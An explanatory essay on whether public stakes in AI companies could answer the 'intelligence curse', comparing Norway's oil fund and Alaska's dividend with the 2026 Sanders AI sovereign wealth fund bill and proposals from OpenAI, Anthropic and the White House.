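# Public Ownership Stakes in AI as an Answer to the Intelligence Curse

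## The intelligence curse and the fund its authors propose

The intelligence curse is the hypothesis that governments and companies would lose their incentives to invest in ordinary people once AI, rather than human work, produces most of a country's wealth. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who argue for it in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than comparable countries.

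If the income from AI goes to whoever owns the AI companies, one answer is for the public to own part of them and live partly on the proceeds. A public stake means shares that citizens hold directly, or that the state or a public fund holds for them. The usual vehicle is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests public money for long-term returns. Norway keeps its oil money in one, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from another. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has taken up the idea for AI. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, asks whether the government should make AI companies transfer half of their stock to such a fund.

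*Controlling the capital after AGI*, by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes sovereign wealth funds, where the government owns the capital and distributes the dividends, from "universal basic capital", where people own assets themselves, possibly with limits on selling them.

### Why anyone powerful looks after ordinary people

Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape the world around them. They attribute little of these actors' behavior to goodwill. People provide taxes to states and profits to companies. They can also affect who holds power by voting and, as a last resort, threatening a regime.

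The return explains much of what governments ordinarily do. Most rich states tax a wide range of human activity, so they collect more when their citizens produce more. That gives them a selfish reason to build schools and roads, run honest courts, and keep a safety net under people who take risks. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms have offered engineers high salaries, stock options and free laundry to keep them from leaving for competitors. In both cases, people have labor leverage, the bargaining power that comes from others needing their work.

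Labor-replacing AI is AI that does most paid human tasks better or more cheaply than people do. Drago and Laine consider it a real prospect, since OpenAI defines its own goal as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A company that can rent such a system has no reason to hire people, and a state that relies on taxes from AI companies gains nothing by educating people to work. Even jobs where customers will always want a human, such as teaching, may not be safe. Drago and Laine accept that parents will still want human teachers, but they worry that nobody with money will have a reason to fund the school.

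One objection to the argument is that companies need customers, and people without wages buy little. Drago and Laine answer that companies and states could trade with one another in land, energy, computing power and robots, while businesses that serve ordinary consumers close. This seems the most speculative step in the argument, because no existing economy has done without wage earners altogether. Oil states get by without their own citizens' spending, but they sell to foreign economies that depend on wage earners.

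The political reason weakens more slowly, because people keep their votes, at least on paper. But Drago and Laine expect AI to make surveillance far more thorough and to supply cheap autonomous drones, so an uprising would no longer be a credible threat. Armies and civil services would also need fewer people to go along with an order. Drago added a historical argument in an interview that the Future of Life Institute released in September 2025 as *Breaking the Intelligence Curse with Luke Drago* and the Cognitive Revolution podcast reissued as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. English lords could force Magna Carta on their king because they controlled wealth of their own, and Drago thinks democracies tend to begin where many people hold something that a ruler has to bargain for. If he is right, the vote depends on economic power, and losing the economic reason eventually weakens the political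 one.

### What oil can and cannot show

Most of the evidence comes from the comparison with oil. A rentier state gets its income mainly from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. Its rulers need to get the oil out of the ground and to a port, which better schools do little to help. Drago and Laine's starkest case is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

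Drago and Laine also suggest a way to tell whether the intelligence curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. When rich countries rely on AI companies for revenue as these states rely on oil, they would say the curse is taking hold. This measure is rough, since Norway already meets it and Norwegians live very well. It identifies states that could neglect their people and still fund themselves, whether or not they do.

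"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that AI will be a worse curse than oil, which runs out and needs people to drill for it. AI keeps improving, and with robotics it would take over work in the economy, the army and the bureaucracy.

A reader of the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* fairly objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the pair to show that institutions made the difference. Drago and Laine have somewhat better evidence in a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. Results also vary among autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar income per head, but Oman's ruler spent oil money on public services and Equatorial Guinea's mostly did not.

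On the Limitless Podcast, where both authors discussed the essay soon after it came out, Drago called the resource curse an analogy and said the case did not rest entirely on it. The essay also draws on the shift from bronze to iron weapons, an example from McInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favored a small elite in chariots. Iron let rulers arm much larger armies, and power and wealth spread further down the social hierarchy. Drago and Laine conclude that people do better when the state needs many of them, but they call this a pull and not a law. In the later interview, Drago offered counterexamples, including George Washington's decision to give up power.

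The same forum reader also objected that the scenario needs AI to stop improving just when it can do every job but is not yet dangerous. Drago and Laine, however, expect gradual progress, with robotics as a bottleneck and several companies and countries competing, so AI would dominate the economy for a long period while people still run things. If a single system or company pulled far ahead instead, it would matter much less who held the shares.

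### Two ways out, one of which closes

Drago and Laine find two ways countries have fully broken a resource curse. One is good institutions, which can hold the income and spend it for the public. Norway did this with a stable democracy and a capable civil service that were in place before it found oil. The other is diversifying the economy into sectors that employ many people. Saudi Arabia is attempting this now. It has also loosened some restrictions on women, which Drago and Laine think is no coincidence.

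*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that economic diversification will fail as a remedy once AI replaces labor. The Saudi government has a motive to develop its people because it fears the end of the oil age, but a government living on AI income would have no similar end to fear. It also follows from the paper's definitions that if AI does nearly all paid work better than people, no labor-intensive sector remains to diversify into. A country could still diversify before that point, and much of the paper's own program amounts to doing so.

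### Why not simply pay everyone?

The usual answer to mass unemployment is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Drago and Laine doubt that governments will provide one, or at least one that is large enough and lasts.

One problem with a broad basic income is paying for it. Interest rates and public debts are high, and the US Social Security fund was projected to run out of money in 2033 even without mass layoffs. The authors cite economic modeling suggesting that growth fast enough to fund a broad basic income would come only with general-purpose robots. Office workers would probably lose their jobs before then, so people would need the income before governments had the revenue to provide it.

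Competition between states makes the tax harder to impose. AI companies would pay most of it, so a country that imposed it could fall behind a rival that did not. A government that made companies hand over shares would have much the same worry. Drago and Laine also point out that states would struggle to extend payments to non-citizens, which would leave people in countries without large AI companies with very little.

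Their third reason comes from *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, which attributes the large reductions of the past to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. They do not count on a deliberate, peaceful reduction because such reductions have been so rare, and particularly not when every government is courting the owners of capital. In a footnote, they allow for an exception because people without jobs would have a lot of time for politics.

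These reasons for doubt don't amount to a proof. The budget problem is about timing. Scheidel's history mostly concerns fortunes people already held, so it may be less relevant to a bargain over wealth that doesn't exist yet. Drago and Laine cite work by Huang and Manning in favor of acting before advanced AI arrives rather than redistributing afterward. The time for that may be short. In his earlier solo version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expected society to be stuck with its outcome one to five years after AI that outdoes people at most economic activity becomes widely available.

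If the payments do come, the best default outcome in the essay is a richer, more unequal and far more static version of Norway. Income from machines gives everyone a high standard of living. But capital now buys superhuman work in any field, so a person who starts without it cannot out-think or out-work those who have it. People's ambitions are limited to local social and political games. Families owe their rank to what a relative did before AI took over, and Drago and Laine imagine someone explaining that an uncle was on the technical staff at OpenAI. Their worse cases include a permanent aristocracy of AI trillionaires and human extinction, but they still regard this outcome as a real loss. A successful public fund might produce something fairly close to it if nothing else changed.

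### The fund and the warning

Drago recalled on the Limitless Podcast that the January 2025 drafts proposed no solution, and that he and his coauthor spent the next few months looking for one. The resulting chapter, "Breaking the Intelligence Curse", first proposes defenses against AI-enabled catastrophes, partly because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralize control of AI. It then proposes spreading AI to individuals, followed by strengthening democratic institutions.

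Public ownership appears at the very end of *The Intelligence Curse*, among the policies for democracy. Drago and Laine want governments to prepare for a world in which many people provide no immediate economic value. If that world arrives, one option is "a sovereign wealth fund with public ownership stakes in highly automated companies". The fund would have to pay a set percentage directly to citizens. Another option is a constitutional requirement that governments meet basic needs. They think either would keep consumer businesses alive and give people money to start their own ventures.

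"The Intelligence Curse" says little else about the fund. It does not explain how the fund would acquire its shares, how large the stakes should be, or what the set percentage is a percentage of. These details matter a lot because ownership can shrink. When a company issues new shares to others, an existing shareholder's percentage falls, which is called dilution. For example, a fund with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of it, but if the company sells 100 new shares to other investors, the fund owns a twentieth. Expropriation is when a state takes property without paying for it in full.

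Drago and Laine open the chapter that contains the fund by warning against relying on such measures: "institutional solutions alone won't be stable." They fear that the curse will take hold while people are still building the institutions, through either a slow fall in labor's share of income or a coup. They also doubt that the finished institutions would last, because the incentives around them would work against them.

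So they prioritize spreading AI to individuals over institutional reform, which they call an important complement. This follows from their diagnosis. Someone whose AI agent runs on their own judgment and local knowledge earns an income that the state can tax, so the state gains when that person does well, as it does now. A citizen dividend, a regular equal payment from a public fund, instead moves money from the fund to citizens, which supports them but doesn't give anyone a new reason to need them.

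Yet Drago and Laine concede that tools that make people more productive are not a permanent fix either, that fewer and fewer people will be able to compete with AI, and that institutions will matter more as this happens. They would turn to a fund when human work has lost most of its value, which is also when they trust institutions least. They hope that by then ordinary people will own parts of the AI economy and hold power in their own right, and they would bar AI systems from owning assets or company shares. They do not say whether a citizen's claim on a state fund would count as that kind of power.

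Drago returned to Norway's fund in the September 2025 interview, mostly as a caution. He said full automation would put more pressure on institutions than oil did, and he doubted that the United States had institutions even as good as Norway's. In the bad future he sketched for 2040, the country has passed a basic income, but it is too small to live on decently and its politics are unstable. His interviewer, Gus Docker, asked why society could not simply extend the protection it gives to pensioners. Drago replied that pensioners have spent some forty years working and paying in, and that American workers used their leverage to win better treatment for the old. He feared a world of "pensioners forever with no way to actually bargain". As remedies, he argued for openly available AI models and for tools that keep a worker's knowledge under the worker's control. He acknowledged a bias, since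 Workshop Labs, the company he co-founded, builds such tools.

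## Norway's oil fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway spends the proceeds of its oil fund on public services. Alaska divides the proceeds of its fund between services and the yearly dividend, and a dispute over that division went to the state's supreme court. Citizens cannot demand a particular amount in either place.

### From the North Sea to the Norwegian budget

Norway began producing oil in 1973. Foreign companies paid for the first exploration, and the state then became increasingly involved in production through its own oil company, Statoil (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik 2011, *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*). The government also relied on a tax regime that guaranteed it a large income from oil (Listhaug 2005, *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*).

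The government uses some of this petroleum income in its yearly budget and deposits the rest at Norges Bank, the central bank. If the budget needs more petroleum money than comes in, the government withdraws the difference. The bank's investment arm puts the deposits into shares, bonds, property and renewable energy, all outside Norway. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026) gives the fund's value as 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026. That is about $2.29 trillion, according to the trade newsletter Universal Asset Owners (2026).

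Most of this money came from investment returns rather than directly from oil. Since 1996 the state has paid in 6,285 billion kroner and withdrawn 687 billion, while returns have added 15,210 billion, about two thirds of what the fund is now worth. A new AI fund would start without those three decades of returns, so it would need either a very large first endowment or a long time to grow.

A payout rule limits how much a fund may spend or distribute each year. Norway's limit is 3% of the fund's value, as Grytten and Hunnes (2021) note in *Ethics, resource rent, environment and petroleum policy*. The fund has earned an average of 4.51% a year since 1998 after inflation and costs, so keeping to the limit should leave it larger in real terms in an average year. At the June 2026 value, 3% is roughly 680 billion kroner. Paying that out equally in cash to Norway's population of about 5.6 million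 would give each person around 120,000 kroner, or $12,000.

Norway makes no such payment. The money goes into the state budget alongside ordinary taxes, and people receive it as health care, education and other services. Mehlum and colleagues attribute this choice to voters' interests. Tax cuts mostly help the rich, public services mostly help the poor, and people with above-average incomes are a minority. This explains why Norway preferred services to tax cuts, but not why it has no dividend, since an equal payment would also favor poorer voters.

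Some of the spending also brought more people into work. Subsidized higher education and the growth of day care in the 1970s helped raise women's labor force participation from under 40% to nearly 80%. Mehlum and colleagues conclude that the welfare state increased employment overall. But this increase depended on employers wanting the extra workers, so Norway's success with oil rests partly on the incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine expect to disappear.

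Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) names the Norwegian people as the fund's owners, represented by the government and the Storting, Norway's parliament. In practice, Norwegians control the fund only through these representatives, and they cannot sell a personal share or collect a payment from it. The Storting passed the law that governs the fund and can amend it. The Ministry of Finance writes the investment mandate, and the central bank carries it out. This arrangement keeps ministers out of individual investment decisions, but it does not stop a parliamentary majority from spending more.

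### Why Norway may be hard to copy

Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry, found it hard to assess how far other countries could follow Norway's example. In the passage that Drago and Laine quote, Holden says Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and points to a bureaucracy with little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinized the system. His doubts were mainly about countries at a very different stage of political and economic development, so they apply less to a fund in a rich democracy.

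Mehlum and colleagues trace these institutions back further. In 1900, Norway was among the poorer countries in Europe, with income per person 40% below Denmark's. As it developed its timber, fish and hydroelectric power, more people gained the vote, and industrial workers built a strong labor movement. By the time oil arrived, many groups could stop a small elite from taking the income. On this account, the labor movement had helped build the institutions that later shared out the oil money. A country that builds its AI fund only after workers have lost their leverage would not have that help.

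The best evidence from elsewhere comes from Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*. They mainly study what happens after a country's oil discoveries peak and it begins to find less new oil. They chose the peak because they think it depends more on geology, and less on politics, than the first discovery does. Drago and Laine instead describe the paper as a study of what happens after a country discovers oil.

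To estimate what would have happened without the peak, they built a "synthetic" version of each oil country. This was a weighted average of countries that had no peak, with weights chosen to match the oil country's earlier level of democracy, income, education and other characteristics. They compared each country with its synthetic version on a standard democracy index that runs from −10 to +10. They also repeated the calculation for countries without a peak, to see how often a similar gap would appear by chance.

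Masi and Ricciuti started with 15 developing countries and dropped three because the synthetic versions matched them poorly. In the remaining 12, democracy after the peak was on average 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Cameroon, Chad, the Republic of Congo, Sudan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan had significant long-run losses. Brazil's loss faded after about ten years, while Mexico and Tunisia showed no clear pattern. Gabon seemed to gain, but Masi and Ricciuti attribute this to political reforms that followed protests in the 1990s. India and Colombia, the only two that were highly democratic beforehand, had no significant change.

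These results support Holden, but not very strongly. The claim that democracy protects a country rests on two cases, and the sample does not include Norway or any other rich country. Some of the comparisons are also unconvincing. Synthetic Vietnam is about 36% Bulgaria, 30% Mali and 12% Portugal, all of which became democracies after the mid-1970s. Thirty years after the peak, real Vietnam scored −7 and its synthetic version about 6. Communist rule seems much more likely than oil to explain that gap.

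Masi and Ricciuti's explanation, which they leave for others to test, also fits AI poorly. They suggest that rulers shut out rivals when discoveries slow down because there is less left to share, and that democratic limits on rulers prevent this. AI income would presumably be growing, so rulers would need a different reason to shut people out.

### What Alaska's constitution protects

Oil companies paid Alaska large sums in the 1970s for leases to explore and drill, according to Courthouse News. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal, the money saved in the fund, but may not spend it. The income is much less protected, since the amendment sends it to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law" (quoted in the Anchorage Daily News, 2017).

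The dividend comes from an ordinary law that the legislature passed in 1980. Its formula took 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five years, roughly one average year's income, and set aside half of that for equal payments to eligible residents. Using five years softened the effect of a bad year in the markets. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000, according to Fortune (2022). For more than three decades, the state paid the dividend according to the formula.

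### The 2016 cut and the court case

In 2016, Alaska had a multibillion-dollar deficit, and lawmakers failed to agree on a plan to deal with it, according to an Associated Press story on iNFOnews. Governor Bill Walker, a former Republican who no longer belonged to a party, then cut the money for dividends by about half with a line-item veto, which let him strike out or reduce single items in the budget. Walker later called this "by far" his most difficult decision as governor, but told the Associated Press (2017) that it was necessary if there were to be any dividends in the future.

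Democratic state senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators, Rick Halford and Clem Tillion, sued. They argued that the law required the fund's managers to release nearly $1.4 billion for dividends despite the veto (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*). A lower court ruled against them in November 2016, and they appealed.

The appeal depended on a clause in Alaska's constitution that forbids dedicating state revenue to one purpose in advance. Wielechowski argued that the 1976 amendment and the dividend law together made an exception for the dividend, so the state had to pay it automatically. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It found that the amendment made no such exception for the fund's income, based on the amendment's plain meaning and what its drafters and the voters had intended.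 The legislature therefore has to approve the use of that income through the normal budget, and the governor can veto that spending, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Wielechowski v. Alaska* (2017).

A government can halve what citizens get from a fund while following every rule that protects it. Alaskans received $1,022 each in 2016. The formula would have given them about twice as much, the Anchorage Daily News reported, so a family of four lost roughly $4,000. Nobody had touched the principal, and the court had found that Alaskans had no right to the payment, so the governor had not violated one.

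Wielechowski wanted to write the old formula into the constitution to protect it from a veto. The amendment would need the legislature's approval and then a public vote. The legislature still decides the dividend amount, and it set the 2025 payment in a bill, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025).

### A dividend that competes with schools

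Since 2018, lawmakers have used the fund's earnings to help pay for government as well as dividends, and have tried to limit the total they withdraw. The dividend has varied considerably since then. In 2022, lawmakers gave it half of the permitted withdrawal, and the payment exceeded $3,000. The 2024 payment was $1,702, including a one-time energy relief payment of $298.17, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*.

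Alaska residents each got $1,000 in 2025, the least since 2020 (Fortune, 2025). The first check, in 1982, was also $1,000, but American consumer prices have more than tripled since then. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

Alaska's 2025 dividend was small, but it was expected to cost the state $685.3 million, more than any department except education and health, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund, then worth $83 billion, pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year, while oil supplies about a third of state revenue. So a larger dividend leaves less for schools and clinics unless lawmakers raise taxes or draw on savings. A national AI fund that became a main source of government revenue would have the same problem.

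Encouragingly, Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, through recessions and falls in the oil price. The Juneau Empire reported that since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, and the increase in 2026 fits the pattern. Politicians evidently expect voters to care about the check. But the pattern also means that, besides the fund's earnings, the amount depends on the political calendar, which a fixed formula would prevent.

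### How AI differs from oil

Norway and Alaska had rights over their oil before they set up their funds. Companies needed the state's permission to drill and accepted leases and taxes in return. Private investors already own the AI companies, so the public would have to buy shares, tax the companies and invest the revenue, or require them to hand over shares, as Senator Sanders proposes. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, argues that AI is not a natural resource and that its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. If a government targets their ownership, they may invest less or move abroad, whereas an oil field has to stay where it is. The essay does not estimate how large these effects would be, but they give AI companies a kind of bargaining power that Norway's oil companies had much less of.

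A fund built from shares in AI companies would also be less diversified than Norway's. Norway uses its fund to move wealth out of oil, and energy companies make up only 2.9% of its shares, so most of the savings should survive a collapse in the oil price. The AI fund would keep most of its money in the industry it came from. If AI companies lost their value, the fund would shrink and the government's tax revenue from them would probably fall too.

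A reasonable argument for taking that risk is that people who may lose their wages to AI would want to own something that gains value when this happens, and AI shares could gain more than shares in the whole economy. How well this works depends on whether AI companies keep the profits. If competition drives down the price of AI, the gains might go mostly to the businesses that use it, and a broad fund would protect people better.

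Norway already owns a good deal of the industry indirectly, through its oil fund. Technology companies make up 32.2% of the fund's shares, and its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, credited Asian technology stocks in particular for its record profit in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026). The fund bought those shares on the open market. A government that received AI shares directly could move toward the same mix by selling some of them each year and buying other shares, though it would lose any votes attached to the shares it sold.

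## The Sanders bill and the AI companies' own proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would give the U.S. government half of every large AI company without the government paying for it. Sanders argues that companies built AI from books, songs, computer code and conversations that many generations produced, so the public should share the income as Alaskans share the income from oil. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration have discussed smaller and mostly voluntary versions of the idea.

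### How a company would hand over half of itself

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from running AI data centers, making chips and other equipment for them, developing or selling AI models, or making advanced robots. It would therefore cover chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A model would count if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, and the Treasury would adjust this threshold every year as training methods improve.

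Under the bill, companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, enough to leave the Treasury with 50% of all shares after payment. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the government, because issuing 50 would give it only a third of the company (50 out of 150). *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, gives the same calculation. Sanders's official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a tax of "50 percent of their equity", which a reader could easily take to mean 50 new shares in this example.

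The company pays no cash. Its existing shareholders bear the cost, because dilution halves each one's percentage stake. Another clause taxes shares that the company issues later. The Treasury must also receive half of every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that some founders use to keep control. The government would get as many of those as already exist.

Many of these companies also have other businesses. The bill gives them 90 days to separate the AI business, which is very little time. After that, the AI business could not share directors with a non-AI company or belong to one. The bill also does not specify how to divide a product like Google's search engine, which runs partly on AI models.

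A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%. A company usually couldn't avoid the requirement by moving abroad if its old shareholders still held most of it, or if its managers and a good part of its business stayed in the United States. These rules partly answer the Hoover Institution's worry that AI firms would leave. But founders could still start their next company somewhere else, and investors might still put less money into a young company because they expect to lose half of it once it reaches $200 million in sales.

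### Who would vote the public's shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the speaker of the House. Sanders's office calls the names bipartisan, but majority leaders would write every list, and the only partisan limit is that no more than four members can belong to the same party. One member would represent labor and another public safety or national security. Three seats would go to people with experience in managing large funds, in AI and in privacy.

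Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies or take a job at one for five years after leaving.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares allow. These directors could pursue the commission's goals at the expense of profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

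In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed published before the bill, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each board and the power to block harmful decisions. Half the votes would block any proposal that needs a majority. They would not pass one if every other shareholder objected, but some shareholders never vote, so the commission would probably win most of the time. Citizens would have no vote of their own and could influence the commission only through the president and Congress.

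### What $7 trillion would pay

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office based its $7 trillion estimate of the fund's value on current share prices (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. This is a ceiling, because Congress could spend some or all of the money on health care, education and housing instead.

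Congress could also spend less than 5 percent of the fund's value. According to the official summary, the fund "will distribute 5 percent," but the bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate that amount. Lawmakers would have to approve the spending each year, as Alaska's legislature does with its dividend.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reported that the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders told reporters the payouts would come from the companies' dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion.

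That seems far out of reach for now. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year in May 2026, but it was only approaching its first profitable quarter. Nvidia is very profitable, but Prospect, a British magazine, points out that it invests in some of the companies that buy its chips, which makes it hard to tell how much of the boom is real. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are unprofitable. Unless that changes, the first payments would probably be much smaller than $1,000.

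Even the full amount is small next to what people earn from work. Prospect puts the total earnings of U.S. workers in 2024 at almost $12 trillion, so $350 billion would replace about 3% of that. The fund would have to be worth $24 trillion for a 5% payout to replace a tenth of those earnings, and $240 trillion to replace all of them.

Sanders expects the fund to grow with the AI companies until it can help guarantee everyone a decent standard of living. If AI replaced most workers, its owners might well become rich enough to make this possible. But the growth would have to come before people lost their jobs, or at about the same time. Drago and Laine objected to a basic income because they thought the growth probably wouldn't come in time.

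### Who would bear a fall in value

Sanders's office also claims that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." This is true only in that the government would not have paid for its shares. When a company loses value, its shareholders bear the loss, and the public would be the largest shareholder.

If AI shares fell by half, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and the most it could pay each person would fall from about $1,030 to $515. The cut would come quickly because the bill averages the fund's value over a single year, while Alaska's old formula used figures from five years. If Congress relied on the fund to pay for health care, it would then have to cut services, raise taxes or borrow.

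The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but it does not stop Congress from using other money. Lawmakers who depended on the payout would have an extra reason to do so.

### What the companies and the White House have offered

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a compulsory tax in shares years before Sanders did. Under his American Equity Fund of 2021, any company worth more than a set amount would have given the fund 2.5% of its value in shares every year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If the fund kept all of its shares and companies issued no others, it would own about 22% of a company after ten years and half after about 27. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, as under the Sanders bill, but much more gradually. The formula does not specify the threshold or who would vote the shares.

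OpenAI's more recent proposal is vaguer. In April 2026, the company called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, so it would be less exposed to a fall in AI shares than Sanders's fund. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to finance it, including whether anyone would have to contribute. It also did not specify how large the fund should be or who would vote its shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Sanders cites the proposal as industry support for a sovereign wealth fund, but it does not support a 50% tax.

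A more specific offer followed in July, when OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% of its shares and hoped that other AI companies would do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The talks were at a very early stage. One possibility was to put the shares into Trump accounts, investment accounts for children. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

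If every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave up 5%, the public would own about $700 billion in shares. A 5% payout from that would be roughly $100 a person.

President Trump had already told reporters in June that the public could receive "pieces" of the AI companies and become a partner in them. Axios (June 2026) reported that supporters of the idea in the industry had stakes of 1–5% in mind. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a plan in which OpenAI would donate the shares and Anthropic would not take part.

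The administration has not decided who would vote such shares. It could ask for more control than 5% of the votes would give it. Its "golden share" in US Steel, for example, lets it veto some plant closures. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether officials wanted something similar from AI companies.

Anthropic proposes different policies for different levels of unemployment. With unemployment around 5%, its main proposal is universal capital accounts, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. These would give children, young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI a share in AI companies, and account holders could draw on the money while changing careers. At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would add longer and more automatic unemployment insurance. It would turn to new forms of redistribution only if unemployment passed its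 historical peaks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for workers, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. The accounts would be personal property, unlike a claim on Sanders's fund, but owning one would not necessarily give people a say in the companies. If an account held AI shares through an investment fund, the fund's manager would normally cast the votes.

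Sanders thinks Altman's ideas do not go far enough because the public also needs "the ability to stand up and say no". The proposals differ more on this point than on money, and only Sanders has set out in detail how the public's votes would work.

### Would an owner still regulate?

The most common objection to all of these plans is that a government that owns AI companies will want them to make money. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that such a government would have reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and let companies exploit workers and users. If a large part of the fund were in Nvidia, for example, its managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible. Nathan Sanders and Schneier think AI executives are open to public ownership because they expect to get back more in favorable policy than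 they give up in shares.

OpenAI's offer fits this suspicion fairly well. OpenAI made it while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. A 5% stake would have given the government a financial interest in that decision. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration.

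Nathan Sanders and Schneier's main precedent is Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies. That ownership has not made the companies noticeably greener, and Sanders and Schneier argue that the government's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Norway also taxes oil production, so it would have a reason to protect the industry even if its fund owned no oil shares.

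Their alternative has the same problem. They would tax AI companies, perhaps on the energy their data centers use, and separately build public AI models to compete with private ones. But a government that relied on an AI tax would also want the industry to grow. Ownership probably makes the conflict worse, because share prices can fall as soon as a government announces a strict rule, while tax revenue falls later.

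The commission in the Sanders bill is a partial answer, since its duties include public safety and it can accept lower profits. But Congress, which would both regulate AI and spend the fund's money, has no such instructions. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence and pausing the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A pause would very likely reduce the value of the shares in his proposed fund, which Sanders seems willing to accept. Congress would find it harder to vote for a pause if it were already mailing out checks from the fund.

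### Competition and control

The American Action Forum worries more about what the government would do with its votes. It expects companies to use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Suppliers might then care more about their relationship with the White House than about making the best product.

The Forum also objects that one owner would have directors on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but all of its directors would have the same goals, and the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. This seems right, because if the commission told every AI company to delay a dangerous product, it would be hard to say whether it was protecting the public or organizing a cartel.

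The Forum overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal. The law it cites bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors. Investors may own shares in both, and index funds routinely do, although they own much less than half of each company.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the debate should be about democracy. In their view, a handful of companies are changing work and public discussion, and public shareholding is one way for everyone else to have a say. They point out that governments elsewhere own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and argue that this has kept some jobs from moving abroad.

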